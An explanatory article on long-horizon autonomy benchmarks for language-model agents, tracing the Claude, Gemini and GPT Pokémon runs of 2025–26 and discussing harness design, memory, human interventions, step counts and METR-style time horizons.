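# Long-horizon autonomy benchmarks for language-model agents and the rules on human help

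## What a long autonomous run is made of

A long-horizon autonomy benchmark tests whether an AI system, made up of a language model and the software around it, can pursue one goal through thousands of decisions without a person steering it. The goal might be to finish a video game, run a simulated business or write a large program. Most tests of language models are much shorter. The model answers a question, and someone marks the answer. A long run tests whether the system can plan ahead, remember what it has done and recover from its mistakes. The best-known case is Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player walks through a large map, catches and trains creatures, and wins eight badges on the way to a final championship.

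Games suit such a test because their rules stay the same from one run to the next and a program can check progress. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026), which builds 114 tasks on a recent Pokémon game, starts every attempt at a task from the same prepared save file and uses an automatic evaluator to verify completion. A whole game also has *milestones*, fixed and checkable points of progress such as winning a badge, and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by the share they reach. Early mistakes in a game can also have late consequences, unlike mistakes on a list of separate exam questions. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account by followers of one such project, describes an agent that picked up one item the story requires, left another nearby, and much later had to travel back for it. The drawback of a famous game is *contamination*, which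 is knowledge of the test, such as a walkthrough, that the model took in during training. A contaminated model may know where to go before the game has given any hint.

### Model, harness, agent

A language model cannot play anything by itself. The *model* is the trained language model alone, which takes in text or images and returns text or tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format that asks other software to do something, for example to press a button. The *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is all the software around the model that builds its input, carries out its actions and stores its memory. An *agent* is a model together with its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, uses the words in the same way, and adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both at once. (The guide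 also speaks of an "evaluation harness", meaning the software that runs and grades tests. That is a different thing.)

What goes into a harness? Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, divide it into four components:

- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the model receives every time;
- sub-agents, which are specialised helpers for jobs such as battles or puzzles, often further copies of the same model with instructions of their own;
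- skills, which are reusable routines, from written rules of thumb to programs that find a path;
- memory, a store of facts and plans that lasts through the run.

Their minimal harness has a generic system prompt and a bare connection to the game. The other three places are empty. In their hand-built harness, engineers filled in all four. Real harnesses vary widely between these two.

### One step

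A *step* is one cycle in which the model receives an observation and decides. Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes a harness of roughly 800 lines of code in which the cycle is easy to follow, because it contains little else. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. One step then goes like this:

1. The harness waits until the picture stops changing and takes a screenshot.
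2. The harness adds text. In Hu's design this is the agent's own notes and one fixed line that asks the model what to do.
3. The harness sends the screenshot and the text to the model, along with the system prompt, the list of tools and the recent history.
4. The model states briefly what is on the screen and what it intends, and returns a tool call, say "up, up, A".
5. The harness passes these presses to the emulator. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness throws it away and asks again with the same screenshot.
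6. The game changes. The character walks, or a conversation opens, or a battle starts, and the harness takes the next screenshot.

A step may therefore include one button press or many, and the harness sets the limit. A thousand steps in one harness may involve several times as much play as a thousand in another. Hu's tool description asks for one to five presses at a time. The PokeAgent Challenge counts one action each time the agent outputs presses, however many there are. Readers of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* objected to its comparison of step counts because the developer had let the newest model queue longer sequences of presses than earlier models could.

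Harnesses differ mostly in the text they add. Hu's adds nothing about the game, but many others add *game-state data*, which are facts, such as coordinates, read from the game's memory rather than from the screen. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blogger's analysis of the early livestream of that name, reports that Anthropic's model received its exact location, money and badges, the health of every creature in its team, and the walkable squares on the screen alongside each screenshot. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), an independent developer's page about a similar stream with Google's Gemini model, describes a comparable feed, plus a grid drawn over the picture and a text map that fills in as the agent explores. The developers added these aids because models of that generation read the pixel graphics of an old handheld game poorly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, acknowledges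 that the harness had to translate the necessary information from the screen into text.

### Why memory becomes a problem

The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness resends the history each time, with the newest step at the end. This works until the history outgrows the *context window*, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A screenshot in Hu's harness takes up a couple of hundred tokens.

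In a typical step from the middle of Hu's run, the harness added about 1,070 tokens to the history. Calculated roughly at that rate, the 200,000-token window of the Claude model in the early livestream would be full after fewer than 200 steps. The PokeAgent Challenge puts even the stretch up to the first badge at thousands of steps.

A larger context window has limited benefits. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial that Anthropic published, describes "context rot", in which the model recalls information in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The developer also pays for everything in the window again at each step, useful or not. In the Gemini stream, the model could accept more than a million tokens, but Google's report says that once the history had grown well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat past actions and made fewer new plans. The report calls this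 evidence anecdotal, but it fits the tutorial's warning.

The history of a long run can outgrow the model's context window. Harnesses handle this in two ways, and many use both. *Compaction* replaces old history with a summary. *Notes* are text that the agent writes for itself and that the harness stores outside the history, so they survive compaction.

Hu's loop combines them in about the simplest way possible. For 20 steps, each step adds one screenshot and one reply to the history. The harness then makes an extra request for the model to summarise where it is, what it was doing, what worked and what comes next, and replaces the 20 screenshots and replies with that summary. At step 21 the model receives the system prompt, the summary, its notes and a fresh screenshot. After step 40 the harness repeats the process, and the new summary covers the earlier summary as well as the latest 20 steps.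 The harness keeps the notes separate and returns them in full at every step. They change only when the agent calls a second tool that overwrites them.

Suppose that at step 12 a character mentions a guard who wants a drink before he lets anyone pass, and the agent meets the guard at step 3,000. If the fact is only in the history, it has to be carried through about 150 successive summaries, any of which could omit it because it looked unimportant at the time. If the agent wrote the fact in its notes, it is still there word for word unless a later rewrite left it out.

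Compaction discards history by design, so an error in an agent's notes can persist after the record that would correct it is gone. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* traces a case in which an agent delivered a parcel, an errand from the opening hours of the game, and recorded the delivery in its notes. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote the notes, lost that line and copied the old objective back in. Once compaction had removed the delivery from the history, the notes were the only record left, and they listed the errand as open. The agent walked back to do it again and spent roughly 470 steps on the detour.

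Other harnesses arrange memory differently. In the early Claude stream, the notes had fixed sections for status, progress, objectives and inventory, and after each compaction another language model checked them for outdated entries. The Gemini harness compacted its context about every 100 actions, and in June 2025 its developer still listed notes as a possible addition. An agent may therefore forget because its model is weak or because its memory is poorly designed, and viewers of the stream can't easily tell which.

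### What "the model finished the game" claims

The same difficulty affects every statement about who achieved something in a long run. For example, "The model finished the game" is a claim about the model, the harness, and what people did, although it mentions only the model.

Walking in Pokemon is a good example. The early Claude harness had a tool called the navigator. The model named a spot on the screen, and ordinary code worked out the shortest route and pressed the buttons. The Gemini harness had no such code, so the model plotted its own path or handed the job to a "pathfinder", another copy of Gemini with separate instructions. Both streams show a character crossing a cave and reaching the exit, whichever method found the route. Because of this difference, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a comparison of the two streams, includes a warning about the harnesses with its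 action counts.

Knowledge of the game can also reach the agent in more than one way. Every 25 turns, an observer in the Gemini harness, also running Gemini, criticised the agent's recent play and suggested what to do next in a passage labelled "Walkthrough". The suggestions came from the model's training data. The developer had considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided against it as unfair. The same advice would have been human help if he had pasted it in, but it is contamination when the model recalls it from training. In either case, the advice doesn't show that the agent worked out where to go from what it saw.

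*The PokeAgent Challenge*, by Karten and colleagues, argues that the 2025 demonstrations mixed harness and model so thoroughly that nobody could attribute a success to either. That seems right about the model, but "This agent finished the game" can still be a valid claim if the speaker describes the agent and accounts for any human help.

### Before, during and after

People can help at three different times, and only help given during the run is visible to someone watching it.

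Before the run, people write the prompts and build the tools, which can give the agent a great deal of their experience. Hu's system prompt tells the agent to treat its notes as guesses to re-test. Hu added this rule after a small model noted that "All movement directions fail" and spent its remaining 1,800-odd steps trusting the note over the screen, and every later agent in that harness starts with the rule. Even neutral-looking wording can help. The same prompt once listed what good notes should contain (location, objective, team, lessons), but Hu removed the list after concluding that it was his own memory design hidden in the instructions.

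An *intervention* is anything a person does after the run starts that can change what the agent sees, knows or can do. Hints are interventions, as when the developer in the first Gemini run told the agent that it had to speak to a certain character twice to obtain a key. So are repairs and restrictions. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that the developer corrected glitches and limited the agent's use of escape items. Karten and colleagues, writing with the same developer, say that people watching the livestream rewrote the system prompt and the ready-made tools by hand. The definition deliberately includes changes that weren't meant to help or didn't give away an answer, because restricting an item can save an agent from a bad habit just as advice can.

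Human help in one run can also carry over to a later one. During the first Gemini run, a person who had watched an agent struggle with the boulder puzzles near the end of the game added a sub-agent for them to the harness. Nobody had to intervene at the boulders in the second run, but it began with that sub-agent in place.

A *frozen harness* is one whose prompts, tools and code do not change during the run. An *autonomous run* is a run with a frozen harness and no intervention beyond what its published rule allows. The rule for the second Gemini run, for example, allowed the developer to step in only if a limitation of the system left the agent completely stuck, and he would then fix the fault and restart the run from the beginning. In a harness built by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, however, the model rewrites its own system prompt and tools as it plays. No person intervenes, but the harness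 changes during the run, so it is not frozen in this sense. A report of such a run needs to make clear which parts people fixed in advance and which parts the agent could change.

After the run, people choose what to publish, and that choice can greatly affect what a reader should conclude. If an agent finishes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that fails four times out of five has about an 89 per cent chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic's guide calls this quantity pass@k and also describes the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which for the same agent in ten attempts is about one in ten million. When Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had beaten a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, Hu could find no published number of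 attempts. The announced run may have been the only one or the best of twenty, and a recording of it would not show which.

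## The Pokémon runs of 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence on how language models play Pokémon comes from three livestreams. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, runs Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, runs Gemini Plays Pokémon. The third, GPT_Plays_Pokemon, shows OpenAI's models.

The games in these runs are closely related. Red and Blue, from the 1990s, are almost identical apart from a few creatures, and FireRed is a later remake of Red. Yellow Legacy is a fan-made revision of Yellow, another early game, and Crystal is a sequel with sixteen badges. Near the end of Red, Blue and FireRed, the player crosses Victory Road, a cave with boulder puzzles, then fights four strong trainers called the Elite Four, followed by the champion.

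The table lists the main runs in order. The Claude and Gemini streams at first called steps "actions". Step counts are not comparable between projects. A dash marks a missing figure.

| When | Model | Game | Harness | Steps or hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run publicised by Anthropic | Red | Hershey's | About 35,000 actions | 3 badges |
| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public stream | Red | Hershey's | Over 200,000 actions | 3 badges |
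| March–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Zhang's, changing during the run | About 106,500 actions, 816 hours | Finished |
| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version | Blue | Zhang's, frozen | 36,801 actions, 406 hours | Finished |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | GPT stream's | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | GPT stream's | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| August 2025 | Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Zhang's, with tools for building helpers | – | Beat the Elite Four |
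| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Zhang's, with tools for building helpers | About 424 hours | Finished |
| Winter 2025–26 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Hershey's | About 230,000 steps | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Hershey's | About 30,000 steps to Victory Road | Stuck there |
| About March 2026 | Gemini | Blue | Zhang's, much reduced | – | Finished |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Hershey's, revised | Not comparable | Finished |
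| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | – | Finished, according to Anthropic |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | Screenshots only | – | Finished, according to OpenAI |

### Spring 2025

Hershey began his project around June 2024, when it was notable if Claude got its character out of the house where the game starts. He told the technology site Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how the model handles very long tasks, and that he returned to the game with each major new model. He first saw "signs of life" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic promoted that model's release with a run that won three badges in about 35,000 actions.

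The public stream went less well, so the publicised run was a poor guide to what the same model would do next time. The stream had passed 200,000 actions and still had three badges when Hershey abandoned it. In another attempt, Claude let all its creatures faint to escape the Mt. Moon cave, woke up in a nearby town, and deleted its notes on the cave because it believed it had found the way through.

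Zhang started his stream on 28 March 2025. He wanted to publicly develop a harness that could get Gemini through the whole game, so he kept changing it as difficulties came up. Gemini became champion on 2 May. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, puts the run at 813 hours, and viewers put it at 816. The stream's timer and action counter were off for roughly the first two days, which is one reason to treat the totals as approximate.

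The second run had a frozen harness. Zhang launched it on 17 May, then restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude stream. Gemini finished in half the time of the first run, but the finished harness may not explain the whole improvement, because Google had also released a newer version of the model. Gemini was also now prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game. The second run took a different route too, through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that is probably the hardest in the game.

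The second run took half as many hours as the first but almost two thirds fewer actions, because the average action took about 40 seconds, up from about 28. Luck and skill are also hard to separate with only two runs to compare. Gemini needed 17 attempts at the Safari Zone, a park with a strict step limit, in the first run and five in the second. In the second run it also needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the champion, partly because its team was weaker than in the first.

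### The Claude and Gemini harnesses side by side

In April 2025, partway through its first run, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude, which had taken 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, publicised the lead and added that Claude had a different harness. Julian Bradshaw, a blogger who followed both streams, examined that caveat in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. The two harnesses had the same general parts, but those parts did different amounts of the work for each model.

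| Part | Claude on Red | Gemini on Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Screen overlay | Grid of coordinates over the screenshot | Similar grid with more detailed text labels |
| Text map | None beyond the current screen | Every square explored so far, with its type, the number of visits and the exits |
| Pathfinding | Code that walks the character to a chosen spot on the screen | From 14 April, a second copy of Gemini that reasons out a route across explored ground |
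| Critic model | "Critic Claude", from time to time | "Guidance Gemini", every 25 turns |
| Memory | Notes that the agent edits, plus summaries | Summaries about every 100 actions, condensed again every 1,000, plus a list of current goals |
| Main period of changes | Before the stream began | During the run |

The text map probably helped Gemini a great deal. When Claude returned to a cave, it received the squares on the current screen and any notes it had written. Gemini received a record of every part of the cave it had already seen, which the harness kept automatically. Bradshaw considered the map and the labels a significant advantage.

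He thought that Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, because it would reliably reach any valid spot the model named. One of his readers strongly disagreed, pointing out that Claude's tool stopped at the edge of the screen, so the model still had to work out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map, and an agent that crosses a maze in one or two turns is less likely to forget its goal. Google reported that the helper found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150, which supports the reader's point about range. People who had watched both streams closely could not agree on which harness helped more with walking, so there was no obvious way to correct for the difference.

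### Why the two runs could not be compared

Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark. On his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he explained that Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked him why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

The developers also had different aims. Hershey tried to give Claude as little guidance as he could. He told Engadget that programming a route through the game for Claude to follow would only have tested whether the model follows instructions. Zhang wanted to find out how far Gemini could get with the right tools, and was looking for whatever would get the agent to the end of the game.

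Bradshaw also objected that the models would be hard to compare even with identical harnesses, because a single attempt took weeks and much depended on chance. Gemini failed one visit to the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. The time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon varied widely with how it happened to wander. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models.

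Another reader called this criticism a straw man, arguing that nobody at Google had claimed to run a rigorous test and that getting so far through the game was an achievement regardless of what Claude was doing. That is fair to the Gemini agent, but Kilpatrick's post compared Gemini with the "next best model", and the two runs could not support a comparison of models.

A friend of Bradshaw's tried all three companies' models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on Red, starting from the same basic harness, which Hershey had released. *Research Notes*, the friend's write-up, reports that all of them struggled to get out of the first room without a refined harness. The friend's early impression was that Gemini was a little better at recognising objects and clearly better at making a map, while Claude gave up mistaken goals sooner. Those differences are modest, and much smaller than the gap between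 the two streams would suggest. The test was informal, though, and the friend kept changing the prompts.

### GPT-5, and a Gemini that builds its own helpers

OpenAI's models produced the lowest step counts. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives 6,470 steps for GPT-5 and 18,184 for its predecessor o3. TechRadar describes these as steps taken by the game's main character, but they are almost certainly decisions by the model, as on the other streams. GPT-5 finished the game in about a fifth of the steps that Claude 3.7 needed for three badges, but it did not play only a fifth as much, because a single decision can move the character many squares. The comparison with o3 is more useful, but it isolates the effect of the model only if both runs used the same harness.

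Gemini 2.5 Pro had written most of the prompts for its own pathfinder and boulder helper in Zhang's harness, which suggested that it might be able to create such helpers unaided. From Yellow Legacy onward, Zhang removed the helpers that people had designed. Karten and colleagues describe how he instead gave the model general tools for defining sub-agents, running code and editing a notepad.

Gemini used them heavily. During the Yellow Legacy run, it kept rewriting a few components for navigation and battle and never settled on a final version. In Crystal, it wrote a table of switch positions to solve a puzzle with several linked doors. Gemini now did work that Zhang had done for it on Blue, although Zhang still chose the tools it started with. The same researchers report that Gemini lost no end-game battles in the Crystal run.

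The Crystal run was also a streamed race between two generations of Gemini, both in Zhang's harness, according to his post *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all sixteen badges and beat the champion and a hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four. This is much better evidence about models than the 2025 contest between Claude and Gemini, because the game and the starting tools were the same, but each model had only one run. The two harnesses would also have come to differ as each model built its own helpers, though those differences are part of what the models did.

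GPT-5.1 also finished Pokémon Crystal, in about 108 hours compared with roughly 424 for Gemini 3 Pro. As with earlier runs, the times are hard to compare because the models used different harnesses and produced answers at different speeds.

### Claude at Victory Road

Hershey kept Claude on Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 4.5 made real progress, but two buildings took up about 70 per cent of the 230,000 steps it had used by the time it was stuck in Victory Road. It reached the first, an eleven-floor office block called Silph Co., after about 29,000 steps and took more than 50,000 to get through it. The key it needed was on the floor, but Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, and when it noticed the key, it often mistook it for a person. The second building, a mansion later in the game, took 112,000 steps.

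The puzzles there require the player to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 made little progress on them in two weeks. Then Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey started again. Nobody knows whether the older model would eventually have got past the puzzles.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but this method was hopeless for the larger puzzles that followed. Stream viewers disagree about whether it couldn't see the switches or mistook them for decoration.

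Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, with a harness that Hershey had changed in several ways. He had added or extended:

- a zoom tool, which lets the model enlarge a region of the screen;
- a store for screenshots, or pieces of them, that the model can look at again later;
- longer sequences of button presses in one step, including several presses of the A button in conversations and menus.

In earlier revisions he had also removed the critic model, some hints about how to read the graphics, and some general advice in the prompt. He had lifted the limits he had set on the notes to prevent mistakes.

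Earlier models had failed at a puzzle that depends on noticing small marks on the floor. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably doesn't explain its success. It did use the tool to read the direction of arrows in a maze. The stored screenshots helped it at least once to tell a Pokémon Center from a shop, but the people who described the run didn't think the screenshots decided the outcome.

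Luck may have helped Opus 4.7 a little. A move called Dig takes the player out of a cave, and earlier Claude models had used it in Victory Road when they became confused, which reset the puzzles they had already solved. Opus 4.7 happened to have no Pokémon that could learn Dig, and it threw away the item that teaches the move.

### Why the step counts of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 do not match

Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses than Opus 4.6, so each step could cover more of the game. For example, an agent that may queue eight presses of A can get through eight screens of dialogue in one step, while an agent limited to one press per step needs eight steps.

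The effect on a whole run could be large. Opus 4.6 took 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road. If a third of them (an invented share) had been single presses of A, and the new rule had let it combine those in groups of four, the same play would have taken 22,500 steps, a quarter fewer, without any improvement in the model. One follower of the stream suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

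Multiplying step counts by an average number of presses would not make the runs comparable, because longer sequences also change how the agent plays. It can run away from a wild creature in fewer steps, so random battles take up less of its context window and more of the puzzle stays in it. But it also makes several moves before it sees the result of the first. An older model allowed to send longer sequences might have gone faster, or it might just have made more mistakes per step.

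Step counts between milestones are also hard to compare across models. Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon when it ran into trouble and went to do something else. Its step count between entering a cave and finally leaving it may therefore include a long errand elsewhere on the map, whereas a model that kept trying would have spent all those steps in the cave.

### With less and less harness

Zhang, like Hershey, reduced the help given to the model. By about March 2026 Gemini had finished Blue again, this time without the text map, the prepared helpers for routes and boulders, or ready-made information about which squares the character could enter. Observers described the new harness as comparable to Claude's. Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs, and it is debatable whether that makes the harness weaker or stronger than one with a ready-made navigator.

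In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or additional game-state data. It published a time-lapse video but left out much of the information needed to check the claim. Hu later reported an independent replication. OpenAI similarly claims in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol beat FireRed on the GPT stream with a harness that supplied only the picture. FireRed has clearer and more detailed graphics than Red, so these runs do not show that either model could have read Red's screen equally well.

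### Which change made the difference?

The series is good evidence that later models needed less help. In spring 2025 the models could hardly leave the first room without a refined harness, and the successful agent had a map, a route planner and a critic. A year later agents were finishing without most of these aids. Better harnesses can't explain that trend, because the developers were mostly removing support while the results improved. Karten and colleagues found further evidence outside the streams when they ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on another game, Pokémon Emerald, in their minimal harness. The median run reached 98 per cent of the milestones, although the agent received a text map of its surroundings.

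When a model needs less help, the improvement reflects everything it learned in training, and part of it may be better recall of a famous game. Some followers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after so much publicity. Others doubted it because the improvement was gradual and looked like earlier ones.

Opus 4.6 failed with the old harness and Opus 4.7 succeeded with the new one, so the runs don't show how much the model and the harness each contributed. Separating their effects would also require several runs of Opus 4.6 with the new harness and several of Opus 4.7 with the old one. If Opus 4.6 finished with longer button sequences and stored screenshots, much of the credit given to the model would belong to the harness. If Opus 4.7 finished without them, the new tools would look unnecessary. Both models might finish under these conditions. If neither did, success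 would have required the new model and the new tools together.

Readers asked for the missing runs when Opus 4.7 finished, but nobody seems to have done them. A full playthrough takes weeks and is expensive. Each of the three main developers had free access only to models from the company named on their stream, so none of them could easily afford the comparison viewers most wanted, a full playthrough by every model in the same harness.

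## Choosing a task that needs planning and memory

Much of a full Pokémon run is spent walking and getting through conversations. These steps cost money to run and don't guarantee that the task tests planning or memory. Before building a harness, a tester needs to know what makes a long task require planning and memory, and how much of each a particular game or simulation requires.

### What makes a task long

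"Long-horizon" has no agreed meaning. Some researchers use it for tasks with many decisions, and others for tasks that would take a skilled person a long time. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tasks in which an agent has to preserve its goals and constraints across many steps. The third meaning best fits what people hope to learn from a Pokémon run. A task is long in this sense if later steps depend on earlier ones, the agent needs information that it can no longer see, and some mistakes are hard to undo.

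A task can take many steps without needing much planning or memory. *TextAtari* (Li, Li et al., 2025) converts 23 Atari games into text for language models to play. In Breakout, one of these games, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air and knock out bricks. An agent can make thousands of decisions, but for nearly all of them it only needs to know where the ball is and which way it is moving. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the player has to fetch a key, get past several traps and use the key on a door elsewhere, and the game gives almost no points along the way.

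A task with relatively few steps can also require planning and memory. Zheng and colleagues tested their harness on 104 everyday office, study and household jobs, in which the agent made about 52 tool calls per job on average. They describe how an agent might research a topic on the web, start editing a document, and forget a formatting requirement from the original request. They kept the harness's memory on in every version they compared, because without it the agent overflowed its context window or lost track of its work and could not finish. Removing both the planning stage and the final check lowered the score only from 0.821 to 0.771. These jobs evidently need memory, but the model can do much of the planning without a separate stage for it.

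### Steps, tokens and human time

Testers measure length in three different units, which can give very different impressions of the same task.

The simplest unit of task length is the step. Li and colleagues surveyed 163 benchmarks and found that web and software tasks typically took fewer than 50 steps. Most text and video games took around 500, and only four benchmarks reached 100,000. Step counts are hard to compare across benchmarks, as they are between the Pokémon streams. At a 2026 conference, Andon Labs showed a slide that listed 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending business, and 175 or fewer for the coding, web and office benchmarks beside it (AI Engineer, 2026). The company's web page, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists 3,000 to 6,000 messages for the same test, perhaps because one turn covers several messages.

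Token counts measure how much text the model processes, and therefore roughly what a run costs, but they are a poor measure of how much there is to remember. A run of the original Vending-Bench used about 25 million tokens, although the model never saw more than 30,000 tokens of history at a time. Most of the 25 million must have been history that the harness sent again. A harness that sent twice as much history would raise the token count without making the business harder to run.

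The third unit is the time that a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, made this unit well known with its *50% time horizon*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the human completion time of software tasks that a model solves with 50 per cent probability. To estimate it, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

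P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. A four-hour horizon therefore means that the model would fail half of four-hour jobs, not that it worked for four hours. An employer could not rely on it for jobs of that length.

The curve treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are also uncertain. METR had to estimate the time for some tasks because no person completed them (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). In this reanalysis, the rate at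 which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. The measure is therefore better suited to following a trend than to deciding how long a particular task is.

In 2026 the best models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. It published new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff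 considered none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Success at a given task length also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the task length at which agents succeed half the time in OpenAI's own work is a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. The gap is large enough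 to take seriously, though OpenAI's figures are estimates and its researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. A tester should not assume that a horizon measured on neat software problems will hold for messier tasks of the same length.

Converting between units is equally risky. Li and colleagues suggest that 100,000 steps would correspond to about a week of human work. But their harness produces about five observations per second of play, so 100,000 steps of an Atari game take roughly five and a half hours. In the original Vending-Bench, one person completed 67 simulated days in five hours, while a model may use tens of millions of tokens on a comparable run.

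### Why the agent has to recover from mistakes

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one failure ends the run. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. For an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time:

- over 1,000 steps, 0.999^1000 is about 37 per cent;
- over 35,000 steps, 0.999^35000 is less than one in a trillion, which is practically zero.

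Gemini's second run through Pokémon Blue took slightly more than 35,000 actions. If a single mistake ended the run, an agent would have to make no more than about one in 50,000 actions to have an even chance of finishing. Gemini made mistakes far more often. For example, it lost to the final trainers several times and still finished the game. Agents that complete such games must therefore recover from most of their errors.

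Adding recovery to the formula shows how much it matters. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step and *r* the chance that the agent recovers from it. Only the mistakes it doesn't recover from end the run, so the chance of finishing is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. With one mistake per thousand steps, the agent makes about 35 mistakes in 35,000 steps. It finishes about 3 per cent of the time if it recovers from 90 per cent of them, and about 70 per cent of the time if it recovers from 99 per cent. Halving the number of mistakes while recovery stays at 90 per cent raises the chance of finishing to only about 17 per cent.

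Real mistakes are not independent, because an agent can act on one false note many times. Recovery also takes time. If each of the 35 mistakes added about 470 steps, as the parcel did in Hu's Pokémon run, the total would be more than 16,000 extra steps. The formula leaves out both effects, so it cannot predict how often a particular agent will finish.

A good task has mistakes that set the agent back without ending the run, and a program should be able to detect both when the agent went wrong and when it was back on course. If any serious mistake ends the run, the tester learns how long the agent lasted but very little about whether it could have recovered. If mistakes have no consequences, there is nothing to recover from. Pokémon meets both requirements fairly well. A player who loses a battle wakes up in an earlier town and has to walk back, and the harness can record both the loss and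 the return.

### What different games demand

No single game covers everything, so the table compares the main designs by what an agent must do, what the task leaves out and what usually counts as success.

| Task | What it demands | What it leaves out | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon and similar role-playing games | Errands across a large map, building a team, remembering places and people | Time pressure, and a map that changes between runs | Milestones, finishing, or steps taken |
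| NetHack | Exploring an unfamiliar dungeon, managing supplies, avoiding fatal risks | A second chance after death | Progress before death |
| TextAtari | Reacting to moving objects and, in a few games, planning a route | Pictures and, in most of the games, long-delayed consequences | Game score compared with a person's |
| Strategy games | Dividing resources between present and future needs, responding to opponents | Fine control, if one action stands for many | Winning, or a score at a fixed time |
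| Factory-building games | Long production chains, layouts that leave room for growth, finding faults | In most cases, clever opponents | Amount produced, or stages unlocked |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Keeping track of stock, cash, deliveries and suppliers | Pictures and movement through space | Bank balance after a year |

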